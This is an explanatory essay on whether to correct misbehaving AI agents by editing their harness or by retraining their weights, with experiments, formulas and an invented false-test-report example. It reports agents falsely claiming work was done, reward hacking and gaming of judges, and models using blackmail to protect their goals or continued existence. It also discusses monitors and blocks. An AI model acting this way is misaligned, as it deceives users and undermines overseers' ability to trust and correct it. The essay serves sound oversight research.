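# Correcting an AI agent in its harness or in its weights: what each choice means for inspection, undoing and lasting effect

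## The two places a correction can go

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps, together with the software that runs it. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits files, runs commands, and then writes a message to the person who set the task. When an agent misbehaves, its developers can edit the software around the model or train the model further. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) call this software the *harness* and describe it as the code and text around a frozen model. Further training changes the *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds to a given input. This choice affects how easily someone else can inspect the correction and whether it can be cleanly undone if it turns out to be a mistake.

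### Harness, trajectory and judge

A language model takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file on its own. The harness supplies the instructions, lists the available tools, executes the tool calls that the model writes, feeds the results back, and ends the run. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Harness*, divide it into five parts: prompts, tool definitions, reusable skills, long-term memory, and "middleware", meaning the main loop and the hooks that can intercept a step. *Meta-Harness* (2026) defines it more narrowly as the code that determines what information to store, retrieve and present to the model, which leaves out checks on the model's output. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* defines it broadly as "the full contract around the model". The broad sense, everything in the agent except the weights, is more useful for discussing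 corrections because many corrections are checks on the model's output. Some authors call the harness a "scaffold". An "evaluation harness" is something else, the infrastructure that runs tests on agents.

A *trajectory* is the full record of one run, including every input, model output, tool call and tool result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish by reporting that it has booked the flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A *judge* scores trajectories and can be a person, a program with fixed rules, or another language model.

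A little notation makes the difference between the two corrections exact. Let H stand for everything that has happened so far in a run, h for the harness and θ for the weights. The harness turns H into an input, h(H), and the model draws its next output a from a probability distribution over possible outputs:

a ~ π(· | h(H); θ)

The symbol π stands for the *policy*, the rule that assigns those probabilities. A harness fix changes only h, replacing it with h′, and a weight fix changes only θ, replacing it with θ′. The harness also controls what then happens to a, such as whether a tool call runs or a message is sent.

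A harness fix can change which inputs reach the model and block outputs after the model produces them, but it doesn't change the model's output probabilities for any given input. A weight fix changes those probabilities, possibly for every input, including inputs unrelated to the failure. Because each output depends on both the harness h and the weights θ, a bad score alone isn't enough to tell which to change. Chen and colleagues write the reward in *Co-Harness* as a function of both, and add that changing θ alters which harness edits are meaningful.

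### An invented example

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on 1,000 repair tasks, and a judge finds the same misconduct in 80 of the runs. In each of them, the agent says in its final message that all tests passed, but the trajectory contains no test run.

Real agents do something similar. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) annotated 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. In 162 of them (37.24%), the agent's own records contradicted or did not support at least one claim. The paper also examined 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user challenged them, and 69.3% of those overstated success. Overstated claims often accompany real edits and checks, and cases like the invented example, in which the agent ran no test at all, may be much rarer. *Built on Broken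 Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), an investigation of coding agents, found that the agent ran some kind of test in 99.7% of requests.

The judge in the example could be a short program. The rules in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* count an agent as having run tests if it called a known test runner, or ran a Python assertion script that writes no file in the repository. They count it as having claimed success if one of its last three non-empty messages says so and the final message does not hedge. Test runs are easier to detect than claims of success. Two independently written versions of the rules nearly agreed on test runs (100% against 99.7%) but gave 56.3% and 61.3% for runs that ended on a passing test and then claimed success. A model can also be the judge. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, compares a report with its trajectory and reaches 93.06% macro-F1,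 a score that gives equal weight to accuracy on faithful and unfaithful reports. That is a good score, but some of any 80 flags would still be open to dispute.

The number of flags also varies by chance, because the model samples its outputs. If the true rate of misconduct is 8% and the runs are independent, a second batch of 1,000 with nothing changed would produce between about 63 and 97 flags 95% of the time. A drop from 80 to 70 after a fix therefore does not show that the fix worked.

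The harness fix for this failure is a few lines at the point where the agent tries to finish:

```
when the model sends a final message:
    log = latest test-runner output in this run
    if there is no log:
        hold the message back
        tell the model: "No test log found. Run the tests first."
    else:
        deliver the message with the log attached
```

The weight fix needs no such text, because the developers use the judge's scores for the 1,000 runs to train the model so that runs like the 80 become less likely.

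### What training does to the weights

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate trajectories that the developers want to see more of. For each trajectory, the training program computes how probable the model makes the recorded outputs, then shifts every trainable weight slightly to make them more probable. It looks for the θ that maximises the sum of log p(τ | x; θ) over the chosen pairs of a task x and a trajectory τ. Tian and colleagues did this for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on travel-planning tasks. They ran it eight times on each of 48 tasks and kept at most the three best runs per task above a score threshold, which left 82 trajectories. Only the model's own outputs counted in training, so it did not learn to imitate the tools' replies. In the invented example, the developers would train on runs in which the agent ran the tests and reported the result correctly, and would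 leave out the 80 flagged runs.

*Reinforcement learning* uses the bad runs directly. The model attempts tasks, the judge scores each attempt, and the update makes outputs from better-scoring attempts more probable and those from worse-scoring attempts less so. This strengthens whatever earned the score, which may not be what the developers intended. The agent in the example can avoid the flag by running the tests, or by wording its claim so that the judge misses it. Yang and colleagues cite a similar case from Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model trained to simulate an environment began adding assurances of success to the tool results it predicted, and its judge scores rose without any improvement in accuracy.

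Either method can change all the weights or only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights trained while the originals stay fixed. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Much of a model consists of large tables of numbers (matrices). LoRA keeps such a matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to it. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 32 have about 262,000 in total, or 1.6% as many. As long as the adapter remains a separate file, the developers can remove it to restore the original model.

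### What to compare

*Legibility of the change* is whether a reviewer can read what somebody altered and why. A reviewer can read the finish check above in a minute. In *Co-Harness*, Chen and colleagues store each harness edit as a record of the changed fields with their old and new values. Subtracting one checkpoint (a saved copy of all the weights) from another also gives an exact list of differences, but that list may contain billions of numbers, none of which has a meaning a reviewer could approve. Akhtyamov (2026) writes in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* that "weights cannot be diffed into named changes; a harness can."

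*Legibility of the effect* is whether the reviewer can tell from the change how behaviour will differ. A readable diff does not guarantee this. Akhtyamov's tamper-evident log establishes which harness was running, but he points out that the same harness can behave differently once the provider updates the model beneath it or a tool returns different data.

Even when nothing else changes, the code for the finish check guarantees only part of its effect. No final message goes out without a log, provided the code recognises test logs correctly. What the model does after the check refuses a message depends on θ. It may run the whole test suite and report honestly, or it may run one trivial test, which produces a log, and then make the same claim as before. If the repository's tests cannot run, say because a package is missing, the check blocks even an honest report of that fact, and the agent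 may keep trying until it runs out of steps. A log also doesn't verify every claim about the work. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent added calls to create missing database tables and announced that the tables would now exist, but its routine discarded every SQL statement. Only a test that exercised the database would have exposed the fault.

A reviewer cannot tell from the diff alone how much a harness change will alter a model's behavior. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models repair tasks with an obstacle that only outside help could remove, such as a source folder the agent had no permission to edit. They then added a tool for asking a human, with instructions for using it. With the tool, Kimi K2.5 made on average 45.0 fewer calls after there was enough evidence that it was stuck, while Qwen3-Coder 30B made 0.9 fewer. The difference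 is partly because the Qwen model seldom reached its step limit even without the tool, so it had fewer calls to cut, but it also asked for help in only 19.7% of the runs where it had the tool.

In a second experiment, the harness reminded the Qwen model of the evidence it had already seen. Claims of verification that the record did not support fell from 13 to 5 in 510 runs, counting only up to the point where the agent stopped or asked for help. Over the complete runs, including work resumed after the obstacle was cleared, they rose from 22 to 32. The rise could be due to chance, and there is only weak evidence that the fall was not, so neither deserves much weight. The rise may have occurred because the reminder led the agent to ask for help more often, so more runs were resumed (217 with the reminder, 83 without) and the agent had more chances to make a claim.

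*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model could predict the effects of its own edits to a coding agent's harness. Over ten rounds, the model named the tasks each edit would fix and those it might break. Of the fixes it predicted, 33.7% occurred, and it predicted 51.4% of the fixes that did occur. Of the breakages it predicted, 11.8% occurred, and it predicted 11.1% of those that did occur. One edit, much like the finish check, was a hook that forced a closing verification before the agent could stop. On its own, this kind of edit raised the success rate on the four easy tasks from 87.5% to 100%, but on hard tasks it lengthened the runs and the rate fell from 51.7% to 50.0%. The edits were readable, yet the model often failed to predict their effects, though an experienced engineer might do better.

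*Reversibility* is whether one correction can be removed on its own, and whether its consequences are removed with it. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) keeps the policy constant while the agent's rules change, and so counts adaptation as reversible. Deleting the finish check is easy, but any notes the agent has saved to memory about how to satisfy it remain. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) therefore says recovery should cover derived skills, memory and caches as well as tracked code. With weights, restoring an old checkpoint removes the bad correction along with every good one trained in since that checkpoint. A correction in a separate adapter is easier to remove, provided the adapter holds no others.

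*Generality* is whether the fix works on new tasks. Developers test it on held-out tasks, which nobody used while designing the fix, and the result depends on how new those tasks are. Tian and colleagues' automatically revised harness raised the 4B model's score on held-out planning tasks from 0.16 to 0.30, but these came from the same benchmark as the tasks used for the revision. When Lin and colleagues moved their finished harness to a different benchmark, it solved 75.6% of 500 tasks, against 75.2% for the plain harness they had started from, a difference of two tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also reports limited generalisation. In the invented example, a general fix would also stop the agent from claiming a deployment it never made, which the finish check does not do.

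The last property, *robustness*, is whether the fix survives pressure or a changed environment. A user who insists on an answer within five minutes may get the model to abandon a trained habit, but the check will still apply. This depends on the agent being unable to edit the check, which *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* states as an assumption about its own evaluator and gate. The check can also fail when the environment changes. If the company switches to a test runner whose output the code does not recognise, the check blocks every run. Replacing the model can undermine both kinds of fix, since a trained correction does not carry over to the new model and, as Lin and colleagues note, a harness tuned for one model often underperforms on another.

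Some, including Akhtyamov, argue that only the harness should change, because a reviewer can read, test, approve and revert a harness edit. Others, such as Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), argue in *SIA* that training supplies something no harness can.

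## Deciding from the failures whether a harness fix can work

Tian and colleagues propose that developers can tell from the failures themselves whether to edit the harness or train the model. They hypothesize that a harness can repair *process failures*, where the run itself goes wrong, for example by looping or running out of steps, and that training is for *content failures*, where the agent finishes properly but delivers poor work. They tested this mainly on DeepPlanning, a benchmark of multi-day travel plans. The agent looks up flights, hotels, attractions and distances through tools, and a program scores its plan against fixed constraints.

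### Sorting the failed runs

A checking program counts a run as healthy if its plan scores at least 0.5. It gives every other run the label of the first signal that applies, in this order:

- **F1, evidence.** Nothing the agent retrieved supports at least half of the plan's factual claims, or the agent passed the harness's exit gate with items unresolved.
- **F2, harness friction.** The harness itself got in the way, for example by blocking ten or more tool calls.
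- **F3, execution control.** The agent made the same tool call three or more times or used at least 90% of its steps, or the harness terminated the run.
- **F4, planning capacity.** No earlier signal applies. In practice the agent nearly always delivered a plan, and the plan scored below 0.5.

Under the hypothesis, F2 and F3 are the process failures to fix in the harness, and F4 is the content failure to fix through training. The 80 runs in the invented coding example, where the agent claims to have run a test that it never ran, would fall under something like F1, because nothing in the record supports the claim.

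The order of the labels affects the counts. A run that loops and then delivers a bad plan counts as a loop failure, so the bad plan is counted only after someone fixes the loop. The name "planning capacity" is also too specific for what the program measures, because F4 covers every failure in which no process signal fires. The model may plan badly, but a prompt that omits a constraint could produce the same label, and a one-line harness edit would fix that.

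### Telling a gain from noise

Before any experiment, Tian and colleagues split 120 tasks into 48 development tasks, which they used for every decision, and 72 held-out tasks, which they used only for reporting. They scored each configuration as the mean of four rollouts, each a pass through the whole task set. A single rollout is a poor guide, since the same configuration of the 4B model scored 0.171, 0.096, 0.176 and 0.190.

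Tian and colleagues treat a difference below 0.035 as noise, a threshold close to two standard errors for a typical configuration. Across 26 configurations, the median standard deviation of one rollout was 0.023. The mean of four rollouts then has a standard error of 0.023/√4, or 0.0115, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of √2 × 0.0115, or about 0.0163. Twice that is 0.033. For the noisiest configuration, with a standard deviation of 0.042, the same arithmetic gives about 0.06, so the threshold is lenient for some configurations. Scores for an unchanged configuration also drifted by up to 0.05 from one night to another, so nearly all the comparisons are between runs from the same night.

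Picking the best of many candidate edits adds a further error, because the winner's score is partly luck. If K candidates each have measurement noise of scale s, the winner's measured score exceeds its true score by at most s√(2 ln K) on average. For 10 to 30 candidates, this limit is 0.05 to 0.06 with one rollout each and 0.025 to 0.030 with four. Tian and colleagues therefore measured the harness again after accepting an edit. In the tenth round on the 4B model, the winning edit scored 0.327 at first and 0.288 when measured again. In an earlier attempt on the 9B model, which lacked this step, one lucky measurement made the score to beat so high that the procedure rejected the next eight edits.

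### What the revised harness changed

The starting harness had a ledger in which the agent recorded its state, a checkpoint partway through the run, an exit gate and four rules that blocked certain actions. In each round, another model, Kimi K3, read evidence from the latest runs and proposed two edits. Fixed rules rejected an edit if, for example, it lowered the mean score by more than 0.02. The 4B model went through 13 rounds with ten accepted edits, and the 9B model went through five rounds with three accepted edits.

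Because an undelivered plan scores zero, the average score S is the delivery rate r times the average quality q of the delivered plans. A change in the score then splits exactly into two parts, with r′ and q′ for the values after the change:

S = r × q

S′ − S = q(r′ − r) + r′(q′ − q)

On the 4B model, delivery rose from 0.59 to 0.88 and quality from 0.266 to 0.332. Most of the gain came from delivering more plans, whichever change is counted first. If delivery changes first, it contributes 0.266 × 0.29 = 0.077 and quality contributes 0.88 × 0.066 = 0.058. Together these account for the measured rise from 0.156 to 0.292, apart from rounding. If quality changes first, delivery contributes 0.096 and quality 0.039.

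The rise in quality is also weak evidence of better planning, because the evolved harness changed which plans the agent delivered. Tian and colleagues compared the model with no harness components to the model with the full evolved harness on tasks where both delivered a plan. Quality was 0.011 higher with the harness on 35 development tasks and 0.022 higher on 48 held-out tasks. Delivering more plans could not have raised the score much by itself either, because the score would have been only 0.266 if the agent had delivered every plan at the original quality.

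The labels for the development tasks moved as follows (share of runs):

| Outcome | 4B before | 4B after | 9B before | 9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 14.3% | 31.8% | 26.7% | 40.6% |
| F1, evidence | 8.6% | 3.1% | 5.2% | 17.7% |
| F2, harness friction | 2.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| F3, execution control | 64.1% | 37.0% | 38.9% | 16.7% |
| F4, planning capacity | 9.9% | 28.1% | 27.1% | 25.0% |

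On the 4B model, F1, F2 and F3 together fell by about 35 points. Roughly half of that drop went to healthy runs and half to content failures, which is why F4 rose from 10% to 28%. Many of the runs that now fail on content probably used to loop before anyone could see that the plan was poor, so the rise in F4 doesn't mean that the harness made the model plan worse.

The 9B results fit the hypothesis less well. Content failures stayed at about 25%, as predicted. But this model already delivered 97% of its plans, so its gain (0.305 to 0.390 on development tasks, 0.323 to 0.442 on held-out ones) came almost entirely from better scores among delivered plans. All three accepted edits changed one file of written lessons, such as a reminder to check hotel locations. These edits improved the content of the plans, even though the share of runs labelled F4 barely moved. The share of runs with largely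 unsupported claims more than tripled, and the same file seems to be the cause.

Tian and colleagues also removed components one at a time. For the 9B model, removing the exit gate, the checkpoint or the blocking rules changed the score by no more than noise, while removing the lessons lowered it by 0.076 on held-out tasks. For the 4B model, removing the lessons lowered the score by 0.120 on held-out tasks, and removing three tools that the procedure had invented lowered it by 0.090. Of the enforcement components, only the 4B model's exit gate clearly mattered. Removing it lowered held-out delivery from 88% to 73%. However, these tests measured effects on a planning score. A developer adds a rule like the finish check in the coding example to stop a false statement from reaching the user, and the rule may do that perfectly without changing the benchmark score.

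The same procedure gave a clearer result on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of tasks on self-hosted websites, where the harness led the agent to deliver more answers but did not make them more accurate. On 117 unseen tasks, the 9B model's score rose from 0.256 to 0.344 and its delivery rate from 49% to 77%, while the accuracy of its delivered answers went from 0.47 to 0.44, a change within noise.

### Why the search stopped

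Five rounds of harness revision produced no measurable improvement in three weaker models. MiniCPM5-2B went from 0.106 to 0.110, Spark-X2.5-4B from 0.153 to 0.155, and Ministral-3-8B from 0.112 to 0.127, all within noise. The edits did change behaviour. MiniCPM5-2B delivered 71% of its plans, up from 61%, but their average quality fell from 0.173 to 0.156. On Spark-X2.5-4B, evidence failures fell from 21% to 7% of runs, while content failures rose from 38% to 60%. Ministral-3-8B had process failures (F2 and F3) to repair in only 7% of its runs.

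Tian and colleagues conclude from these cases, as a rule of thumb, that revising the harness isn't worthwhile if the plans a model already delivers score below about 0.18. They based this threshold on the same nine series of revisions that it summarises, so it needs a test on new models. They did not train the three weak models, so nobody knows whether training would have helped. An earlier harness change had helped at least one of them. Moving MiniCPM5-2B from the benchmark's official software to the starting harness had more than doubled its score, from 0.047 to 0.106.

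Tian and colleagues attribute the persistence of the content failures to the limited evidence available in their revision procedure. The evidence package opened with figures about the exit gate and the checkpoint, which mostly did not affect the score, and it included no totals for the constraints the plans had violated. Kimi K3 had to propose its edits in a single call without tools, so it could not look up what the package left out. For instance, the 9B agent often submitted several drafts of a plan in one answer. The package did not show this, no edit addressed it, and the rate was 25.5% before the revisions and 25.0% after. Tian and colleagues conclude that the limit came from this loop's evidence package, not from harness revision in general.

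That explanation is plausible, but the one attempt to act on it didn't support it. The researchers put the totals of the scorer's complaints at the front of the package for another model, Gemma 4 12B. After ten rounds, the score had risen by 0.019 on development tasks and 0.012 on held-out ones, both within noise. Gemma already delivered 98% of its plans, and content failures were its largest class, so the result also fits the simpler view that a harness does little for such a model.

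Work on other benchmarks supports the idea that a stall can come from the search method. *HarnessFlow* (2026) tests a new search method with the same budget of 15 candidate harnesses as *Meta-Harness*. The harnesses it finds score 6.6 points higher than those from *Meta-Harness* on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 7.2 points higher on TAU2-bench. A developer who stopped when the older method no longer found improvements would have wrongly concluded that changing the harness could not produce those gains.

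Wang and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that a harness search may look productive only because it gets many attempts at each task. They gave several methods five attempts each on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Without test results to guide it, harness revision averaged 67.4% across three models, slightly below the starting harness's 68.2%. Running the unchanged harness five times and letting the model pick its best attempt gave 72.3%. On 34 held-out tasks, the revised and original harnesses both averaged 63.2%. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no such comparison. Their gains on held-out tasks can't come from memorising tasks, but retrying with the old harness might have produced equal gains.

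The same group got a very different result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent must discover by playing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it refined its play under a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could rewrite its own memory, skills and tools during a game. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2, and on one game from 11.8 to 100. The edits were specific to each game, so they aren't a general correction, but they show that a poor score under one harness is weak evidence about what the weights can do.

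### Whether training supplied what the harness could not

Hebbar and colleagues make the strongest claim for training, that it builds "domain intuition that no prompt or scaffold can instil". Their system, SIA, can either edit the harness or train an adapter for the model gpt-oss-120b. In LawBench, one of its three tests, the agent writes a program to identify which of 191 charges fits a description of a Chinese criminal case. The first harness scored 13.5%. Harness edits added a conventional text classifier and raised accuracy to 50.0%, where it levelled off. The system then switched to reinforcement learning and reached 70.1%.

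The extra 20.1 points show that 50.0% was not the limit of the whole system. But training always came after the harness search had stalled, so the gain doesn't show that training was necessary. SIA lacks a harness-only run that continues with the same additional budget as training, perhaps with a different search method. It also lacks a run that trains under the first harness, which would show how much of the 70.1% depends on the earlier harness edits. *HarnessForge* (2026) includes both weight training under a fixed harness and harness search around a frozen model among its baselines, and SIA needs this kind of comparison.

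Hebbar and colleagues may also have trained on their test data. They report accuracy on 913 test cases that they call held out, but they describe the training attempts as scripts "executed against the test split". If that is literally true, the reward came from the same cases as the final score, and 70.1% is weak evidence of accuracy on new cases. The harness stage may have the same fault, since the model that edited the harness read results from the evaluation dataset.

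In another SIA test, the agent had to fill in missing measurements in gene-expression data. Harness search stalled at a score of 0.241. The first trained checkpoint reached 0.289 by adding two lines of code that round the results to non-negative whole numbers, a step no harness version had contained. Training found this correction, but it didn't have to stay in the weights, because anyone can paste the two lines into a harness, where they will work with the untrained model. The same is true of the third test, in which training cut the running time of a GPU program from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds, because any agent can reuse the finished program. A finished travel plan can't be reused in this way, because every request needs a new one.

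### New tasks solved, or old ones solved more often

A higher score can mean that the agent now solves tasks it could never solve before, or that it more often solves tasks it used to solve occasionally. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, separate the two by running every task many times. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen runs succeeded is

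1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average over tasks is called pass@k. Suppose a harness fix raises the success rate on a task from 10% to 60%. Then pass@1 rises by 50 points, but pass@64 was already above 99% and hardly moves. Kim and colleagues call this elicitation, and they speak of expansion when coverage at large k grows too.

Their gains on LawBench came mostly from elicitation. An optimised harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt success rate on 100 cases from 18.86% to 44.00%. The share of cases solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 53% to 56%, with seven cases gained and four lost. About five-sixths of the single-attempt gain came from cases that the model also solved sometimes with the old harness. These percentages are not comparable with SIA's because the set-ups differ. For a developer with a set of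 judged failures, this is still a real improvement, since users see one attempt and not the best of 64.

Some harness changes did widen the range. One HotpotQA question asks who produced a film that the agent must first identify as *Blow Out* and then look up. The old harness used its second search to repeat the question, so Qwen3-8B never saw the page with the answer in 128 runs. The optimised harness searched for the film, found the page in 125 runs and answered correctly in 122. Checking whether the needed information ever reached the model would have shown that the harness was at fault, and it costs much less than a training run. Without that check, someone reading the 128 failures could easily have blamed the model.

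Optimising the harness helped less on harder questions. On the hard part of HotpotQA, coverage in 128 attempts was 70.7% with the old harness and 70.7% to 73.2% with the optimised ones, against 78.0% for the larger Qwen3-32B with the old harness. Kim and colleagues then repeated the optimisation with more weight on hard questions. Single-attempt success rose to 59.3%, level with the larger model, but coverage stayed at 73.2%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 41 hard questions, so the remaining gap would be two questions. On hard tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone apps, the optimised harnesses raised coverage from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%, so the HotpotQA result doesn't hold for all hard tasks.

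Kim and colleagues compared harness changes with larger models and with longer reasoning, but not with training the same model. Training might not have done better on this measure. They borrowed the test from a dispute over reinforcement learning, in which some researchers found that training also mostly made models succeed more often on problems they could already sometimes solve, while others found that it let them solve new ones.

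A harness fix can also fail because the model ignores it. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write harness updates and measured how much six of them gained from using such updates. Which model wrote the updates made little difference. The average gain differed by at most 3.1 points between the best and worst writer on any benchmark, and updates from the small Qwen3.5-9B were about as useful as those from Claude Opus 4.6. Which model used the updates mattered much more on SWE-bench Verified, where Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points, the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4, and Opus 4.6, which already solved 74.2% of the tasks, gained 2.6. The pattern is less clear on other benchmarks. On SkillsBench, which tests whether agents can use written procedures called skills, Qwen3-32B and Opus 4.6 both gained 5.8 points.

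The SkillsBench records show two separate reasons for small gains, which are that models often didn't load a skill or didn't follow it once loaded. Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, against 96% for Opus 4.6. A judging model found that Qwen3-32B followed the skill in 14% of the runs where it loaded one, against 76% for Opus. Its adherence score also fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end of the run, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as reliably as Opus but followed them only 35% of the time.

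Lin, Wu and colleagues recommend training models to load and follow their harnesses, though they did no training themselves. Failures to load and failures to follow seem to need different remedies. In one of their cases, Qwen3-32B identified the right skill but put the loading request inside a larger action, which the environment did not accept. A more forgiving parser would fix that, or the harness could insert the skill itself. There is a stronger reason to train when a model follows the harness less closely as a long run goes on. Even then, the problem affects only fixes that work by advising the model, which the finish check in the coding example does not do.

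### The frozen-weight ceiling

None of these experiments could try every harness, so showing that no harness can fix a given failure takes a different kind of argument. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) offers one for agents that revise their own work. It assumes that each draft z has a quality V(z) that cannot exceed some bound B, and that each round of revision adds an expected gain η. The gains can't add up to more than the difference between the first draft's quality and B, so they must shrink to zero if revision continues forever.

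To apply this to an agent with frozen weights W, they make two assumptions. The first is that rewriting the harness can enlarge the set of results the agent can reach while W stays the same. An agent might write and keep a script that isolates a test, which lets it check patches that it couldn't check before. The second is that the weights set a maximum, V\*(W), on the results the agent can reach through any harness *the model can construct*. Under these assumptions, self-revision levels off at or below V\*(W), and going higher requires a change to the weights or the architecture.

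Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues say that they prove neither assumption. The second contains most of the conclusion, since it assumes a limit that depends only on the weights. It also covers only harnesses that the model could build for itself, so the result does not limit what the agent can do with a route planner or database that a developer adds and the model could never have written. The argument also provides no way to calculate V\*(W), so a developer whose harness search has stalled can't tell whether the agent is near the ceiling or far below it.

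Their own data are inconclusive. On 55 coding issues, Claude Sonnet's average gain per round of revision fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029. But the program stopped revising an issue once its tests passed, so later rounds had fewer and harder issues. In real development sessions, the amount of changed code also fell from one commit to the next, as it did in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools.

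They therefore describe a decisive experiment, which they did not run. It would keep the model and the set of tasks fixed and try four harnesses in turn, starting with no tools, then adding the ability to run tests, then code search, and finally the ability to write tools and keep them. For each harness, the experimenters would record the gain per round and the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. If that share stayed the same across all four, these harnesses would not be expanding the range of tasks the agent can solve, which would count against the first assumption. The experiment would not test the second assumption, because results from a finite list of harnesses cannot establish a limit on all harnesses.

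### What "only training can fix this" can mean

One meaning is that the correction is *impossible under any harness*. If "harness" is read broadly, this is hard to defend for any task that software can do, because a harness could contain a hand-written travel planner or call a second, better model. To make the claim precise, a developer has to say what the harness may contain and what the original model must still do itself. Even then, the experiments above do not prove it for even one failure. The strongest candidates for this kind of failure are dispositions, such as a readiness to cheat when a task is hard, because a check can block a forbidden act without removing the tendency behind it.

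A second meaning is that *this search did not find a harness fix*. The evidence for content failures in Tian and colleagues' study and the 50.0% plateau in SIA both support this much. The finding is useful if it is reported with the search method, the budget and the evidence available to the search. Before treating it as a reason to train, a developer can check whether the needed information reached the model, show the editor which constraints the failed outputs broke, and try a different search with the same budget. The two-line rounding fix suggests that it's also worth asking someone who knows the subject.

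The third meaning is that a harness fix exists but needs *too much computation at run time*. With the old harness, GPT-OSS-20B solved 53% of the LawBench cases at least once in 64 attempts, against about 19% on a single attempt. A harness that always made 64 attempts could in principle reach that 53%, but it would use 64 times as many runs and need some way of recognising the right answer. A better harness can also reduce the number of steps. In a separate and less controlled test by Tian and colleagues, Kimi K3 scored higher with an evolved harness and needed 8.4 steps per development task, down from 19.7.

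If a harness fix adds cost d to each run and training the same correction costs T, including the tests afterwards, training is cheaper once the agent has done more than T/d runs. Suppose T/d is 50,000, but the developers expect to replace the model after 20,000 runs and lose the trained correction with it. In that case, they should keep the harness fix.

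## Misconduct that instructions and checks contain but may not remove

In most cases of cheating on tests, false reporting and overstepping authority, the model is able to behave properly but has a *tendency* to do something else some of the time. For example, an agent that claims to have run a test when it hasn't could have run the test or left the claim out, whereas an agent that writes a poor travel plan has often done as well as it can. A tendency that the harness only restrains will show wherever the harness has a gap. The failure labels F1 to F4 don't identify tendencies, because they record how a run went wrong and not what else the model could have done.

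### Telling a tendency from a lack of skill

One sign of a tendency is that the model knows the rule it breaks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the same models disavowed such strategies, so they had some idea of what the user wanted.

Another sign is that the model behaves well when nothing pushes it to misbehave. Gemma-2-2B, one of the models in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), can answer a neutral question correctly and then contradict its own answer when the user offers a tip for a more welcome one. Teaching it more facts would not help. In June 2025, VentureBeat reported on Anthropic's tests of 16 models in simulated companies, where the models could read company email and act on their own.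 When their goals or continued existence were threatened, models from every major developer took harmful actions such as blackmail. Lack of skill is a poor explanation for that behavior too.

Some apparent tendencies to misbehave turn out to be a lack of skill. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company used internally for very long tasks. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that a model trained to remember them better stayed within bounds for longer. If an agent exceeds its authority because it forgot a limit stated six hours earlier, it needs a better memory or a harness that repeats the limit.

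The easiest way to tell the two apart is to change one instruction and run the same tasks again. If conduct improves sharply, the model already had the ability. If nothing changes, the developers learn less, because the model may be unable to comply or may not be following the instruction.

### Asking, blocking and reporting

Suppose the company in the invented example also uses its agent to review code changes for security faults. In some reviews the agent writes that it traced every place where user input reaches the database. The trajectory shows that the agent opened the changed files, but contains no search or reasoning that would amount to tracing. The finish check from the coding tasks doesn't help, because this task produces no test log. Requiring proof that the agent opened every changed file wouldn't help either, because the agent did open them.

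The company can still take three kinds of measure in the harness. The first is to add an instruction to report only the checks that the agent carried out. This may make false reports less likely, but any false report the model still writes reaches the reader unchecked. The effect lasts only as long as the instruction is in the input and the model attends to it.

A change to the harness can block an action, for instance by taking away the agent's right to approve code changes. A false review then can't put faulty code into the product by itself. But the agent is as likely as before to write a false review, and an engineer who trusts it may approve the faulty code.

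Or it can add a *monitor*, a second model that checks each review against its trajectory and flags unsupported claims. This gives somebody a chance to act if the flag arrives in time and they believe it, but it doesn't make the false report less likely either.

A rough formula shows how the measures combine. Let p be the probability that the agent attempts the misconduct in a run, b the share of attempts that a block stops, and d the share of the remaining attempts that a monitor catches before they do harm. The rate of harmful misconduct is then

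r = p(1 − b)(1 − d)

Instructions and training lower p, while blocks and monitors act on b and d and mostly leave p alone.

Suppose the agent writes false reports in 8% of 1,000 reviews and an instruction halves that to 4%. No permission system can recognise a false sentence, so b, the share of attempts blocked, is zero. If the monitor catches 60% of the 40 false reports, 16 still get through. If it also flags 5% of the 960 honest reports, the engineers receive 48 false alarms and 24 correct ones, and they may soon stop reading the flags. Where a block is also in place, the monitor's catch rate, d, is probably lower than the rate measured on ordinary misconduct, because attempts that get past a block are likely to be less obvious.

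### The same tasks under different harnesses

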